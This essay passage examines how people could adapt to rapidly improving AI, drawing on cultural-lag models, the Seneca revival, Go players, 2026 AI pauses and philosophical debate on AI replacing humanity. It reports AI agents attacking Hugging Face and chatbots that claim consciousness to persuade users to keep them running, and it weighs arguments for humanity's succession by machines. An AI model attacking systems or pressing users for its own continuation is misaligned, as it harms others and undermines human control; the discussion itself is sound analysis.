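Suppose that each year a culture closes a quarter of the gap between its customs and its conditions, and conditions then change by one unit. The gap grows at first but never exceeds four units, because at that size the culture closes one unit a year, as much as the new conditions add. People are always somewhat out of date, but they do not fall further behind. Now suppose that the yearly change doubles every year, from one unit to two, four and so on.

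| Year | Gap if conditions move one unit every year | Gap if the movement doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 819 |

In the doubling case, the gap grows without limit, and faster cultural adaptation reduces it only slightly. If culture closed half of the gap each year instead of a quarter, it would still be 683 units behind after ten years. Ending the doubling helps far more. If, after year five, conditions went back to moving one unit a year, the gap would shrink from 25 units to about 9 in the next five years.

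The calculation probably makes people's situation look worse than it is, because a machine that becomes twice as capable does not always require twice as much adjustment. When chatbots learned to write passable essays, some teachers replaced homework essays with supervised exams, and they did not have to change again when chatbots began to write excellent ones. Such an adjustment can last through many rounds of improvement. An adjustment that depends on machines being bad at something, such as assigning essays about last week's news, may last only a few months.

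### When copying others stops paying

The pace of change also affects how much people can gain from one another's experience. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who have built mathematical models of cultural evolution since the 1980s, start from the fact that copying others takes little effort but can pass on outdated knowledge.

Suppose a young plumber can either work out a technique herself, which takes effort equal to a fifth of the technique's value, or copy one with no effort. Copying is the better choice only if the copied technique has more than an 80 per cent chance of still being right. If techniques have a 5 per cent chance of going out of date each year, she does better to copy any technique up to four years old. If the chance is 30 per cent, even a year-old technique is too likely to be out of date, and she does better to work one out herself.

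If conditions hardly change, natural selection can build the right behaviour into the genes. Culture is most useful when conditions change too fast for genes to adapt but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to help their children. Richerson and Boyd have suggested that this is why the erratic climate of the ice ages favoured the human capacity for culture.

Culture may exist to help people cope with change, so premise 5 is odd if it means that culture fails whenever conditions change quickly. But the models support a narrower version of Burhoe's worry. When change is fast enough, older people's experience loses much of its value, and a society that relies on tradition will pass on much bad advice. Its members then need to experiment more for themselves or learn from a teacher who keeps up with the changes, possibly a machine.

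### Adapting before it is too late

Whether a culture can adapt depends on how much time it has as well as how fast it changes. Biologists use the term "evolutionary rescue" when a population shrinking towards extinction adapts in time to survive. Suppose a farmer starts spraying a field with 10,000 insects, two of which are resistant. The ordinary insects decline by 20 per cent each generation, while the resistant ones increase by 10 per cent. If chance does not kill the first few resistant insects, the population falls to about 47 after 29 generations, then recovers to its old size by about the ninetieth.

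At the same rate of resistance, a population of 1,000 insects would probably have had no resistant members and would have died out. Experiments also show that population size matters. In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez moved yeast populations into growth medium salty enough to kill ordinary yeast, and found that larger populations were more likely to recover.

People whose habits happen to suit new conditions play the same role in a culture as resistant insects do in an insect population. When chatbots made essays easy to fake, a college that had always held oral exams could show others another way to test students. If everyone does things the same way, there are fewer such examples to follow. Adaptation would also come too late if people had already lost the means to change course, for example because nobody could run the electricity grid without machines. People could lose those means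 even while the human population was growing.

### The Seneca

Burhoe supports premise 5 with the break-up of societies that met more powerful ones, citing the anthropologist Anthony Wallace. But Wallace is best known for describing a recovery. His book on the Seneca, an Iroquois nation from what is now New York State, ends with what Anisfield-Wolf's *The Death and Rebirth of the Seneca* calls a "moral and religious revitalization".

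In 1779, during the American Revolution, an American army burned many Iroquois towns and their crops. In 1797 the Seneca sold almost all their remaining land, keeping only small reservations. Men could no longer earn respect through hunting and war, and many drank heavily. BackStory's *All Together Now* recounts how a religious movement began in June 1799 around a 65-year-old man named Handsome Lake, while settlers and land speculators were still pressing in.

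Handsome Lake reported visions in which messengers from the Creator said his people should give up alcohol, keep their marriages together and farm with ploughs. Farming had been women's work, so this was a big change for the men. Many accepted it, and Quaker missionaries helped with tools and teaching. The religion that grew from his message still has followers.

Wallace called such events revitalization movements and defined them as organised and conscious efforts "to construct a more satisfying culture" (quoted in FoAM's *Revitalization Movements*). Glazier, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, lists Wallace's five stages: a steady state, a period of individual stress, a period of cultural distortion, the revitalization itself and a new steady state. *Nativism And Revivalism* adds that the new state will almost certainly differ from the old one, even if the movement set out to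 restore the past. Among the Seneca, for example, war permanently lost its place in men's lives, but the people remained Seneca.

Wallace's stages describe movements that run their full course, so they do not show how often societies recover. But the Seneca case shows that a culture can fall apart under pressure from a stronger one and then rebuild within a generation.

### What conquest did that slow learning did not

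The Seneca regained their sense of purpose but not their power, and learning faster would not have let them prevent the flooding of their land. The US government had promised in a 1794 treaty not to disturb them there, but in the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of a Seneca reservation and forced roughly 600 people to move.

The Cherokee, in the south-eastern United States, are an even clearer test because they adapted so quickly. By 1828 they had their own writing system, a written constitution and a newspaper. They took Georgia to court, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. In 1838 soldiers began to force them west anyway, and thousands died. Georgia still wanted their land, even though they farmed it successfully.

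Deaths from disease also depended little on how fast people learned. Smallpox killed a large share of many American peoples, sometimes before they had met any Europeans. Survivors had to rebuild without many of the elders who knew the stories, medicines and field boundaries.

These cases make Burhoe's comparison much weaker evidence for premise 5. They show what happens to people when someone stronger wants what they have, and adapting quickly often did not protect them. If machines, or their owners, took land and electricity from people by force, adapting faster would not save them either. If machines only did people's work better, we could learn little from the history of conquest about how well people could adapt. The closest parallel is dependence on other people's decisions. The Seneca rebuilt their culture but could not prevent the dam, and people who found new purposes in a world run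 by machines might be just as exposed.

### Burhoe's remedy

Burhoe did not expect people to keep up with computers by learning. He looked to religion for help because the anthropologists he had read reported that long-tested religious beliefs sustain a society's morale and good conduct as long as its members find them credible. But many people no longer found them credible. In 1971 Burhoe wrote that no century in the past thousand had changed the conditions of life so radically, and that tradition, theology and philosophy all seemed unable to repair the damage to people's values.

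Burhoe proposed keeping the general form of religion and filling it with science. He replaced the creator who made people the summit of the world with the process that has produced and sorted all forms of life. In his view, a person who serves this process becomes "immortally significant", as past mutations have been. Even failed mutations count, because they helped guide the lines that survived. People might one day deserve honour as the ancestors of computers, just as they could honour the worm and the monkey as their own ancestors. He defended calling this process "God" by noting that physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "indivisible", after they had split the atom.

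The proposal has an advantage over tying people's worth to being the best at something, which a computer can take from them, because no computer can undo their contribution to the history of life. Burhoe also wanted people to keep the goals they had inherited and to continue actively searching for better ways to live.

But the remedy treats the loss of morale without restoring people's influence. Burhoe's believers could be content and still be kept like pets. Handsome Lake's new faith also gave people instructions they could follow immediately, such as to stop drinking and start ploughing, whereas Burhoe's offers few instructions about computers.

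Burhoe's scientific theology may also fail his own condition that people must find a belief credible. Handsome Lake's followers accepted his teaching because they believed the Creator had sent it, and its effect on morale resulted from that belief. People would find it much harder to believe something because a scholar had recommended it as good for morale. Many religious people would add that natural selection cannot love or forgive anyone, while many others could accept all of Burhoe's science and feel no reverence for it. Five critics discussed his theology in *Zygon* in March 1977, and Burhoe (1977) blamed their challenges on his own failure to communicate. If he could not persuade the contributors to his own journal in five years, he had little hope of reforming the world's religions within the few decades he thought computers might need to overtake people.

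Finally, the process that gives people their worth in this scheme would give just as much worth to machines that replaced them.

### What Go players learned

The best-recorded case of people adapting to superior machines is in professional Go, and it took very little persuasion. In Go, a "shoulder hit" presses on an opposing stone from diagonally above. Before 2016, professionals considered it bad play to make one on the fifth line from the edge, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals were trying early fifth-line plays and other AlphaGo innovations within months.

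Professional Go players also got better at the game. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the superhuman program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

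To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory would not help. The roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved, as had moves later in the game. By move 21, about 99 per cent of games differ from every earlier game, so nobody could have memorised the positions. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line.

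The change was largest for new moves. Before the programs arrived, the move that first made a game different from all recorded games scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' index than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Other studies make the improvement look narrower. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) finds that professionals imitate AI mainly in the first 50 moves, because later play is harder to copy. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured strategic tension, meaning how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. In professional games it began to rise around 2008, when weaker programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then levelled off at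 a high level. The timing alone does not prove that programs caused the rise, but general improvement is an unlikely explanation, because stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions than before, but Cerioli and colleagues found that people still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low.

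*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) compares AI's disruption of openings with the record of four centuries of games and calls it modest and short-lived. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before the AI programs arrived. Play may still have improved, because players can make wiser choices from a smaller range of openings.

Go players had unusually favourable conditions, because the rules stayed the same, they could use a program to check how good a move was within seconds, and their living depended on practice. Amateurs had less reason to practise. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people on an online chess site that offers free AI analysis of finished games. Only 29 per cent used it for any of their first 50 games. Those who used it appeared to improve, but the effect vanished once Riedl and Bogert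 accounted for motivated players being more likely to ask for analysis. Stronger players used it more often and more productively, so the gap between strong and weak players widened. Riedl and Bogert also used 42 updates to the site as natural experiments and found that AI feedback made people's play less varied. A culture can thus adapt through its most committed members while most people learn little, and it may lose some of the variety it would need to adapt to the next change.

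Although people learned faster, the best programs still beat every professional. Professionals have kept their role because tournaments admit only human players and forbid them to consult a program during the game, and these rules have protected their livelihoods more than ten years of improvement in their play.

### Slowing the machines

Burhoe wrote that people might be "inexorably" creating their successors, but he never considered whether they could do it more slowly. Deciding to hold a technology back is also a cultural adaptation, as the Amish show, and in the lag model it is the most powerful adaptation available. Suppose conditions have moved twice as far each year as the year before for five years, and the gap between conditions and culture is now 25 units. If conditions kept moving at their year-five speed, the gap in year ten would be about 55 units, compared with 819 if the yearly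 doubling continued.

A short pause achieves much less. If the movement stopped for a year after year five, the gap would shrink to 19 units. But if the doubling then resumed where it had left off, the next year's movement would widen the gap to 46 units, compared with 51 without the pause. The pause would help more if people used the time to write rules that outlast it.

Events in 2026 show how quickly institutions can respond. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators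 inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an incident five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer.

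Legislation has taken much longer.

| Starting point | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI announces a partial pause, August 2026 | About five weeks |
| New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on advanced AI, December 2025 | The law takes effect, January 2027 | About a year |
| The European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | The first postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, December 2027 | More than six and a half years |
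| Industrial accidents become common in the United States, 1850–1870 | Most industrial states have compensation laws, about 1915 | About half a century |

Alfvén's joke about reforms that arrive out of date fits the history of the European Union's AI Act fairly well. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the Act, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026 another law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply that August.

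Companies can act within days because a few managers make the decisions, but those managers can also change their minds. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. In February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason is that a company that pauses alone may lose customers without slowing the technology's overall progress. Governments could solve this problem by binding every company at once. But the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is voluntary, and he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

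Countries have occasionally agreed to restrain a profitable technology in a short time. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. This is strong evidence against the claim that human institutions are always too slow, but it was an easier case than AI. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas AI companies have nothing comparable to sell instead. Governments could also check for cheating from a distance by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was producing one of the banned chemicals again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

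## Whether people would lose their purposes, and whether succession could be good

Displacement by machines has supporters, and many other people think it would be tolerable if the machines were kind. Nobody campaigned for a thinner ozone layer, which made it easier for governments to act on that problem. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that people working on AI in San Francisco often discuss "handover", in which humanity survives in comfort but lets AI decide its future. A developer at one of the large companies told her that he did not prefer this outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. She found almost no satisfying answers to the question of how people would remain useful to one another.

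Handover resembles the future that Burhoe thought most likely, in which friendly computers provide for everyone. Whether that future would be bad depends partly on what people would still have to live for. Some writers argue that humanity could reasonably let machines replace it entirely, if the machines would live better lives.

### A being built to strive

Burhoe thought of a person as a purposeful machine, in which pleasure signals that some strain is easing. He concluded that such a machine is "essentially dead" once it loses the goals it was built to pursue, even if it keeps running. He suggested that descriptions of heaven fail to move people because they promise rest, when people want victory in a struggle. He expected unlimited leisure to turn "to wormwood and gall", and he saw early signs of this in the depression of affluent young people.

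Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to the same leisure. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that governments could tax companies to pay pensions and gradually lower the retirement age until it reached birth. Robots would then run the industries that supported everyone.

The evidence about leisure is mixed. In 1931 and 1932 Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had plenty of free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before the closure, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. That fits Burhoe's prediction, but the villagers were also poor and had lost their standing. Lottery winners can afford leisure, and Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that Swedes who had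 won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. But most of the winners kept working, and those who stopped could still do things other people needed, such as coaching a football team, so neither study shows what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

Burhoe's theory of pleasure also does not explain play well. Young monkeys play more when they are fed and safe, and less when food is short. If pleasure only signalled relief from strain, young animals should enjoy themselves most when life is hard. Play may have evolved because it prepares animals for later struggles, but a kitten enjoys chasing a string whether or not it ever has to catch a mouse. Evolution seems to have made animals enjoy some activities as well as their results, and friendly machines need not take those activities away.

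### Shame, games and redundancy

The philosopher Günther Anders described a different harm in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Human Beings*), published in 1956. At a technology exhibition in California in 1942, he saw a friend hide his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed to bring such clumsy tools near such precise machines. Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", the shame of having been born instead of manufactured. A busy surgeon could feel it as strongly as someone with no work, because it depends on accepting the standard for machines as the right one for judging people. People can refuse to accept that standard.

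In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits asked what people would do if they had no work at all. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there, because without the rule there would be no golf. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need on demand. One resident builds houses because he misses doing it, although he could have one instantly. Another keeps doing science although computers already hold all the answers, much as people do crosswords without looking up the solution.

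In Suits's book, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable argues that the ideal life would consist of such games. But at the end, he foresees that the residents would come to think a life of only playing was worthless, and would persuade themselves that the obstacles were real.

John Danaher, who teaches law and philosophy in Ireland, is more hopeful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomes the end of paid work because many jobs are bad for the people who do them. He admits that automation could cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. But he would rather people develop skills in games, crafts and virtual worlds than become cyborgs to keep up with machines. A climber's skill and her friendship with her climbing partner are real, even if the climb serves no practical need.

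Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem beyond jobs. If a pill kept people fit and a machine planned better gardens than they could, they would lose the practical reasons for exercise and gardening too. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He thinks some purposes would survive, especially those that other people create. For example, if a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a machine can't write it for you.

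Bostrom also considers technology that removes boredom by changing the brain. With it, Burhoe's retired humanity would feel wonderful, and his warning about wormwood and gall would be false. Anyone who still finds something wrong with such a life must think purpose matters for more than how it feels.

### Results and one's own part in them

Burhoe pictures computers that accomplish all human purposes, but someone else can accomplish only some of a person's purposes for her. A woman with malaria wants to be cured and doesn't mind whether a person or a machine discovered the drug. But a man who wants to beat his sister at tennis doesn't get his wish if a robot beats her for him.

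Many people want both to see a goal achieved and to achieve it themselves. A malaria researcher wants the disease gone and would also like to be the one who finds the cure. If a machine finds it first, she would presumably be glad to get what she most wanted, but she would lose her daily work and might not know what to do instead.

Raising a child differs from playing tennis because the child has to live with the result, even though parents, like tennis players, want to do the activity themselves. If a machine could teach a boy to read in half the time and with fewer tears, a father who insisted on doing all the teaching himself would be putting his own sense of purpose ahead of his son's welfare. Nobody is harmed in this way when two people play tennis badly. As machines improve, people may therefore feel more pressure to give up activities whose results matter to others, which are often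 the ones that make them feel needed.

The pressure is weaker when people want a particular person to take part. A girl playing in a school concert wants her father in the audience, and a better listener could not replace him. This partly answers Teslo's worry, because people would remain useful to one another as long as they wanted things from particular people. That desire could fade, though, if patient and flattering machines give many people most of the company they want.

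Burhoe's phrase "essentially dead" would fit a being that cared only about results. People also care about doing things, so they would keep some of their purposes however good the machines became. They could still lose many of the purposes that now take up much of their time, since most jobs exist because somebody wants the result.

### What chess and Go show about motivation

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Interest in chess has grown since then, though some people had expected it to fade. Chess.com, which opened in 2007, had 100 million registered members by December 2022 and 200 million by the spring of 2025. On one day in January 2023, more than 10 million of them were active. Some of the registered accounts are unused, and the growth owed much to the pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, many people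 took up chess in those years, and hardly any of them can have expected to beat the program on their own phone.

Most chess players were never going to be the best, so they lost nothing when computers overtook the top humans. A club player who had always lost to grandmasters could keep playing as before, even though machines could now beat her too. The best players had more to lose. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36, three and a half years after AlphaGo beat him by four games to one. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, he would not be at the top, because there was an entity that nobody could defeat. He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association for years, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason.

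Lee had formed his ambition when the best player in the world was certain to be human. Shin Jin-seo, who turned 16 in the month of the AlphaGo match, grew up studying with programs and became the top-ranked player in South Korea. He could only aim to be the best human player. If this difference is typical, displacement would hurt most in the generation that lives through it, and later generations would choose goals that machines had not already reached. Lee has since designed board games.

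Computers did spoil one part of chess. Professionals now memorise long opening sequences that programs have worked out, and many find this tedious. Some have turned to a version that shuffles the back-row pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. They could repair the game by changing its rules because the obstacles in a game are there for the players' benefit.

A hospital cannot exclude machines the way a chess tournament can. If a machine diagnoses cancer more accurately than any doctor, a rule that only doctors may diagnose would keep their work interesting, but some patients would die because of it. Science falls between the two. A student can enjoy proving a theorem that others proved centuries ago, but research also aims to discover something new, and a scientist who spent ten years rediscovering what a machine had already published would not have done that.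 Games also depend on activities outside them. Somebody has to produce the players' food, and many people enjoy chess partly as a rest from something that matters more. The popularity of chess therefore shows that people can enjoy an activity without being the best at it, but not that a whole life of such activities would satisfy them.

### The case for making way

Burhoe's idea that people might deserve honour as the ancestors of computers becomes more tempting if the pastimes left to people would be enjoyable but optional. He wrote that the "potential parents of a saint or a hero" would presumably rejoice at such a successor, and he noticed that most writers on computers regretted the prospect instead.

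The view that it could be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity is now called successionism and has a small following. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want a different kind of replacement, in which they merge with machines or upload their minds. They also expect biological humanity to be replaced, but by transformed versions of people rather than by separate machines.

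It can be hard to tell which of these someone means. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took Musk to be calling for humanity's replacement. The metaphor doesn't necessarily imply replacement, since a bootloader stays on the computer and runs again each time the computer starts.

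The movement's most appealing image comes from *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), which describes intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. Moravec thought a person has two inheritances, one in the genes and one in the mind. The genes usually survive in children, but much of what a person has learned dies with her. Moravec wrote that culture still depends on human bodies, but that machines maintain more of it every year. Once machines can look after themselves, they could pass culture from one generation to the next without people. If culture is what matters most about humanity, such machines would preserve humanity better than children do.

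The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AI systems are literally descendants of humans because they inherit a great deal of human culture. He uses the definition from the general theory of selection, in which a thing's descendants are any similar things that it causes to exist and that can cause more of the same. Hanson adds that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones, and he thinks people should treat advanced AI as descendants.

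But evolved indulgence is easy to misdirect. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. Hanson could fairly reply that the cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler, whereas AI inherits a lot from people. Then the case for indulgence depends on which human traits the machines inherit. Calling them "descendants" does not settle that, because Hanson also counts a novel and the novels it inspires as descendants, and few novelists would treat those as heirs.

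### Whether an inevitable succession can be voluntary

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that some form of succession is bound to happen. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons:

- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
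- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last of these is premise 4 with intelligence in place of speed. It does not reliably hold among people, since the most intelligent rarely run countries, but the gap in intelligence between people and a superintelligence could be far wider than the gaps among people.

Sutton accepts that some successions would be worse than others, and treats how people should feel about succession as a separate question. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life, and says people can choose whether to view the machines with horror or take pride in them as offspring. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

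Patel objected that kinship is not enough reason to feel comfortable about a future generation. Nazis were human, he argued, but nobody would feel comfortable about a future generation of Nazis. He suggested teaching AI to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents teach their children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, but he agreed that people should try to make the future good and added that any change should be voluntary.

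That last condition is hard to combine with the rest of Sutton's argument. If succession is inevitable, it will happen even to people who refuse it. And if nobody can speak for humanity, as he claims in his first reason, then nobody can consent on its behalf, and people cannot make the shared decision that a voluntary succession would require.

### Shiller's argument

The most careful defence of replacement is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which does not claim that replacement is inevitable. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally important feature of human minds, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody could satisfy.

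His moral premise comes from thinking about future generations. If a government burns coal for another fifty years, the policy changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. People who suffer from the heat in 2200 cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to make the future so much worse for the sake of cheap coal. They must therefore care how well future lives go, whoever lives them. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves, there is also a strong reason to make it much better when this requires only a small sacrifice.

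Human lives use a lot of land, food and energy, and include a lot of misery. Shiller concludes that if the same resources could support artificial beings who lived far better, people should let humanity die out and leave the planet to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have fewer and fewer children over many generations, and the last of them would have artificial company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to do it.

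His answers to objections rely on the designers' freedom. If overcoming obstacles makes a life meaningful, as Burhoe thought, engineers could give the successors the right amount of difficulty, which human beings are unlikely to have already. Even if medicine could one day perfect human beings, it would have to work with bodies that nobody designed for easy repair. If variety is valuable, artificial beings could be more varied than people, and a few small human communities could remain for variety's sake. Alfvén's narrator had a similar idea about people and horses.

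Shiller also says that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. A footnote makes this more tempting by calling it "about as plausible" that people should also remove all animal life from Earth, to end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources for artificial beings.

### If nobody is there to enjoy it

Shiller's argument fails if the successors feel nothing. A planet of machines that composed symphonies and praised the sunset but experienced neither would contain no well-being. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt whether people could ever recognise artificial consciousness, but warns against relying entirely on that doubt, because a better understanding of minds could remove it and leave the moral question unresolved.

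He sketches a reason for optimism. If engineers could copy what neurons do, the resulting creature would behave as people do, and for similar internal reasons. People attribute feelings to dogs on much the same grounds. The case for a chatbot is weaker, because it has learned from billions of human sentences about sadness and joy and could produce a moving account of its sadness whether or not it felt any. A robot vacuum cleaner has an internal model of its surroundings, with its own position marked on it. Moravec thought that such a model was the beginning of awareness in a robot, but few people worry about a vacuum cleaner's feelings.

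Suppose a certain amount of land and energy can support either one human life, worth 6 on some scale of well-being, or ten artificial lives worth 9 each, for a total of 90. If the probability that the artificial beings are conscious is only p, their expected well-being is 90p, which exceeds 6 whenever p is more than about 7 per cent. Someone who decided simply by adding up expected well-being would therefore replace humanity even if there were a 93 per cent chance that the artificial beings were not conscious.

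Earth should remain habitable for something like a billion years. Waiting 10,000 years to learn more about consciousness would use a hundred-thousandth of that time, while a mistaken extinction would waste all of it. So even someone who cared only about total well-being should wait before replacing humanity, provided that people could learn something by waiting and would still have the choice afterwards. Shiller does not make this calculation, and a supporter of replacement has a good reason to resist its conclusion.

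### Whose side to take

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, who died in 2003, would have rejected the terms of the comparison. His essay *The Human Prejudice* defends the habit of caring especially about human beings, which critics call speciesism and liken to racism. Williams answers that racists usually feel the need to invent reasons, such as claims that another race is stupid or dangerous, whereas "she's a human being" is an ordinary and sufficient reason to pull someone out of a river. He also denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which anyone could measure the importance of human life and find it too small. He imagines wise and kindly aliens who decide that things would go better without human beings. He thinks the sensible response to a person who agrees with the aliens is to ask which side that person is on.

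Shiller groups attachment to humanity with biases in favour of one's own sex or race. People have often used "one of us" to exclude those who deserved better, and Williams's defence of that attachment could sound the same to a conscious machine. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a similar warning from Sutton against confining AI agents to an inferior status.

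But most people understand that loyalty has limits. A mother may feed her own children before her neighbour's without despising the neighbour's children, but she may not let them starve to give her own more than they need. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify continuing to have children, but not mistreating machines that can suffer. Shiller's argument requires people to go beyond fairness and give up their place to beings who do not exist yet. Few people think a family ought to give up its home because another family would enjoy it more. Williams's question also fits an invasion better than a gentle extinction, because there would be no opposing side if people chose to have no more children.

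### How much of human value would have to survive

Many successionists expect the machines' lives to be good even if their values are strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued against this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He thinks a future worth having depends on many specific values working together, and that leaving out one could ruin the rest. He compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which reaches a different person altogether. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

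The comparison is probably too strict. A Roman senator would find much of modern life appalling, but modern life is not worthless, and people have lived well under very different customs. Yudkowsky could answer that the senator still shares almost everything with modern people, including love for his children, a sense of humour and a tendency to get bored, whereas machines that arose differently might share much less.

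Shiller can accept the point about fragility, because he assumes that people will choose the successors' traits with care. His argument therefore fits poorly with Burhoe's argument from adaptation, in which nobody selects the winning machines for having good lives. A population that spread by working without rest might displace one that took time to enjoy itself. People who could choose their successors carefully enough to guarantee them good lives would probably control the machines well enough not to need successors. Shiller's case is therefore stronger for a succession that people plan than for one that overtakes them.

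Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a related complaint in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that defenders of succession often begin by claiming that some succession might one day be good, then write as if they had shown that whatever succession happens by default would be good.

### The people alive now

Kulveit also objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. Shiller excludes force, and he accepts that a right to reproduce may leave the choice to each person. But a voluntary extinction would be very hard to complete. Suppose nine people in ten stop having children, while the rest grow in number by half each generation. If their children keep the same attitude to family life, the population will exceed its original size after six generations, or less than two centuries.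 The Amish already grow in much this way. Humanity would die out voluntarily only if every such group changed its mind.

Those who did agree might also lose more than Shiller supposes. He doubts that the last generation would have to feel despair. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine that everyone now alive will live out a normal life but no more babies will be born. He conjectures that many people would lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, planting a forest or handing on a religious tradition. People's present purposes depend more than they realise on strangers who will live after them.

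A successionist can answer that the machines would be those strangers. They might have no use for a cancer cure, but they could look after the forest and add to the music. This would comfort the last people only if they could sincerely regard the machines as heirs, and Sutton himself wonders how a feeling so strong could be a choice. The comfort would be a cruel deception if the machines felt nothing and no one was left to enjoy the forest.

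### Why the idea spreads, and what that proves

Kulveit mainly wants to explain successionism, and he deliberately sets aside whether it is true. He starts from the discomfort of people who work on AI, who know the arguments that it could be disastrous but are helping to build it and want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and people dislike being on the losing side of history. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this discomfort, because it lets them see themselves as heroes and human obsolescence as progress.

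Kulveit argues that no one has to design such a story. People combine ideas already in circulation, such as guilt about how humans treat animals, the campaign against racism and the belief that history has a direction, and the most comforting combinations will spread. AI systems may help them spread, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious and asks for protection can persuade some users to keep it running. Companies counteract this by training their models to appear harmless and often to deny being conscious.

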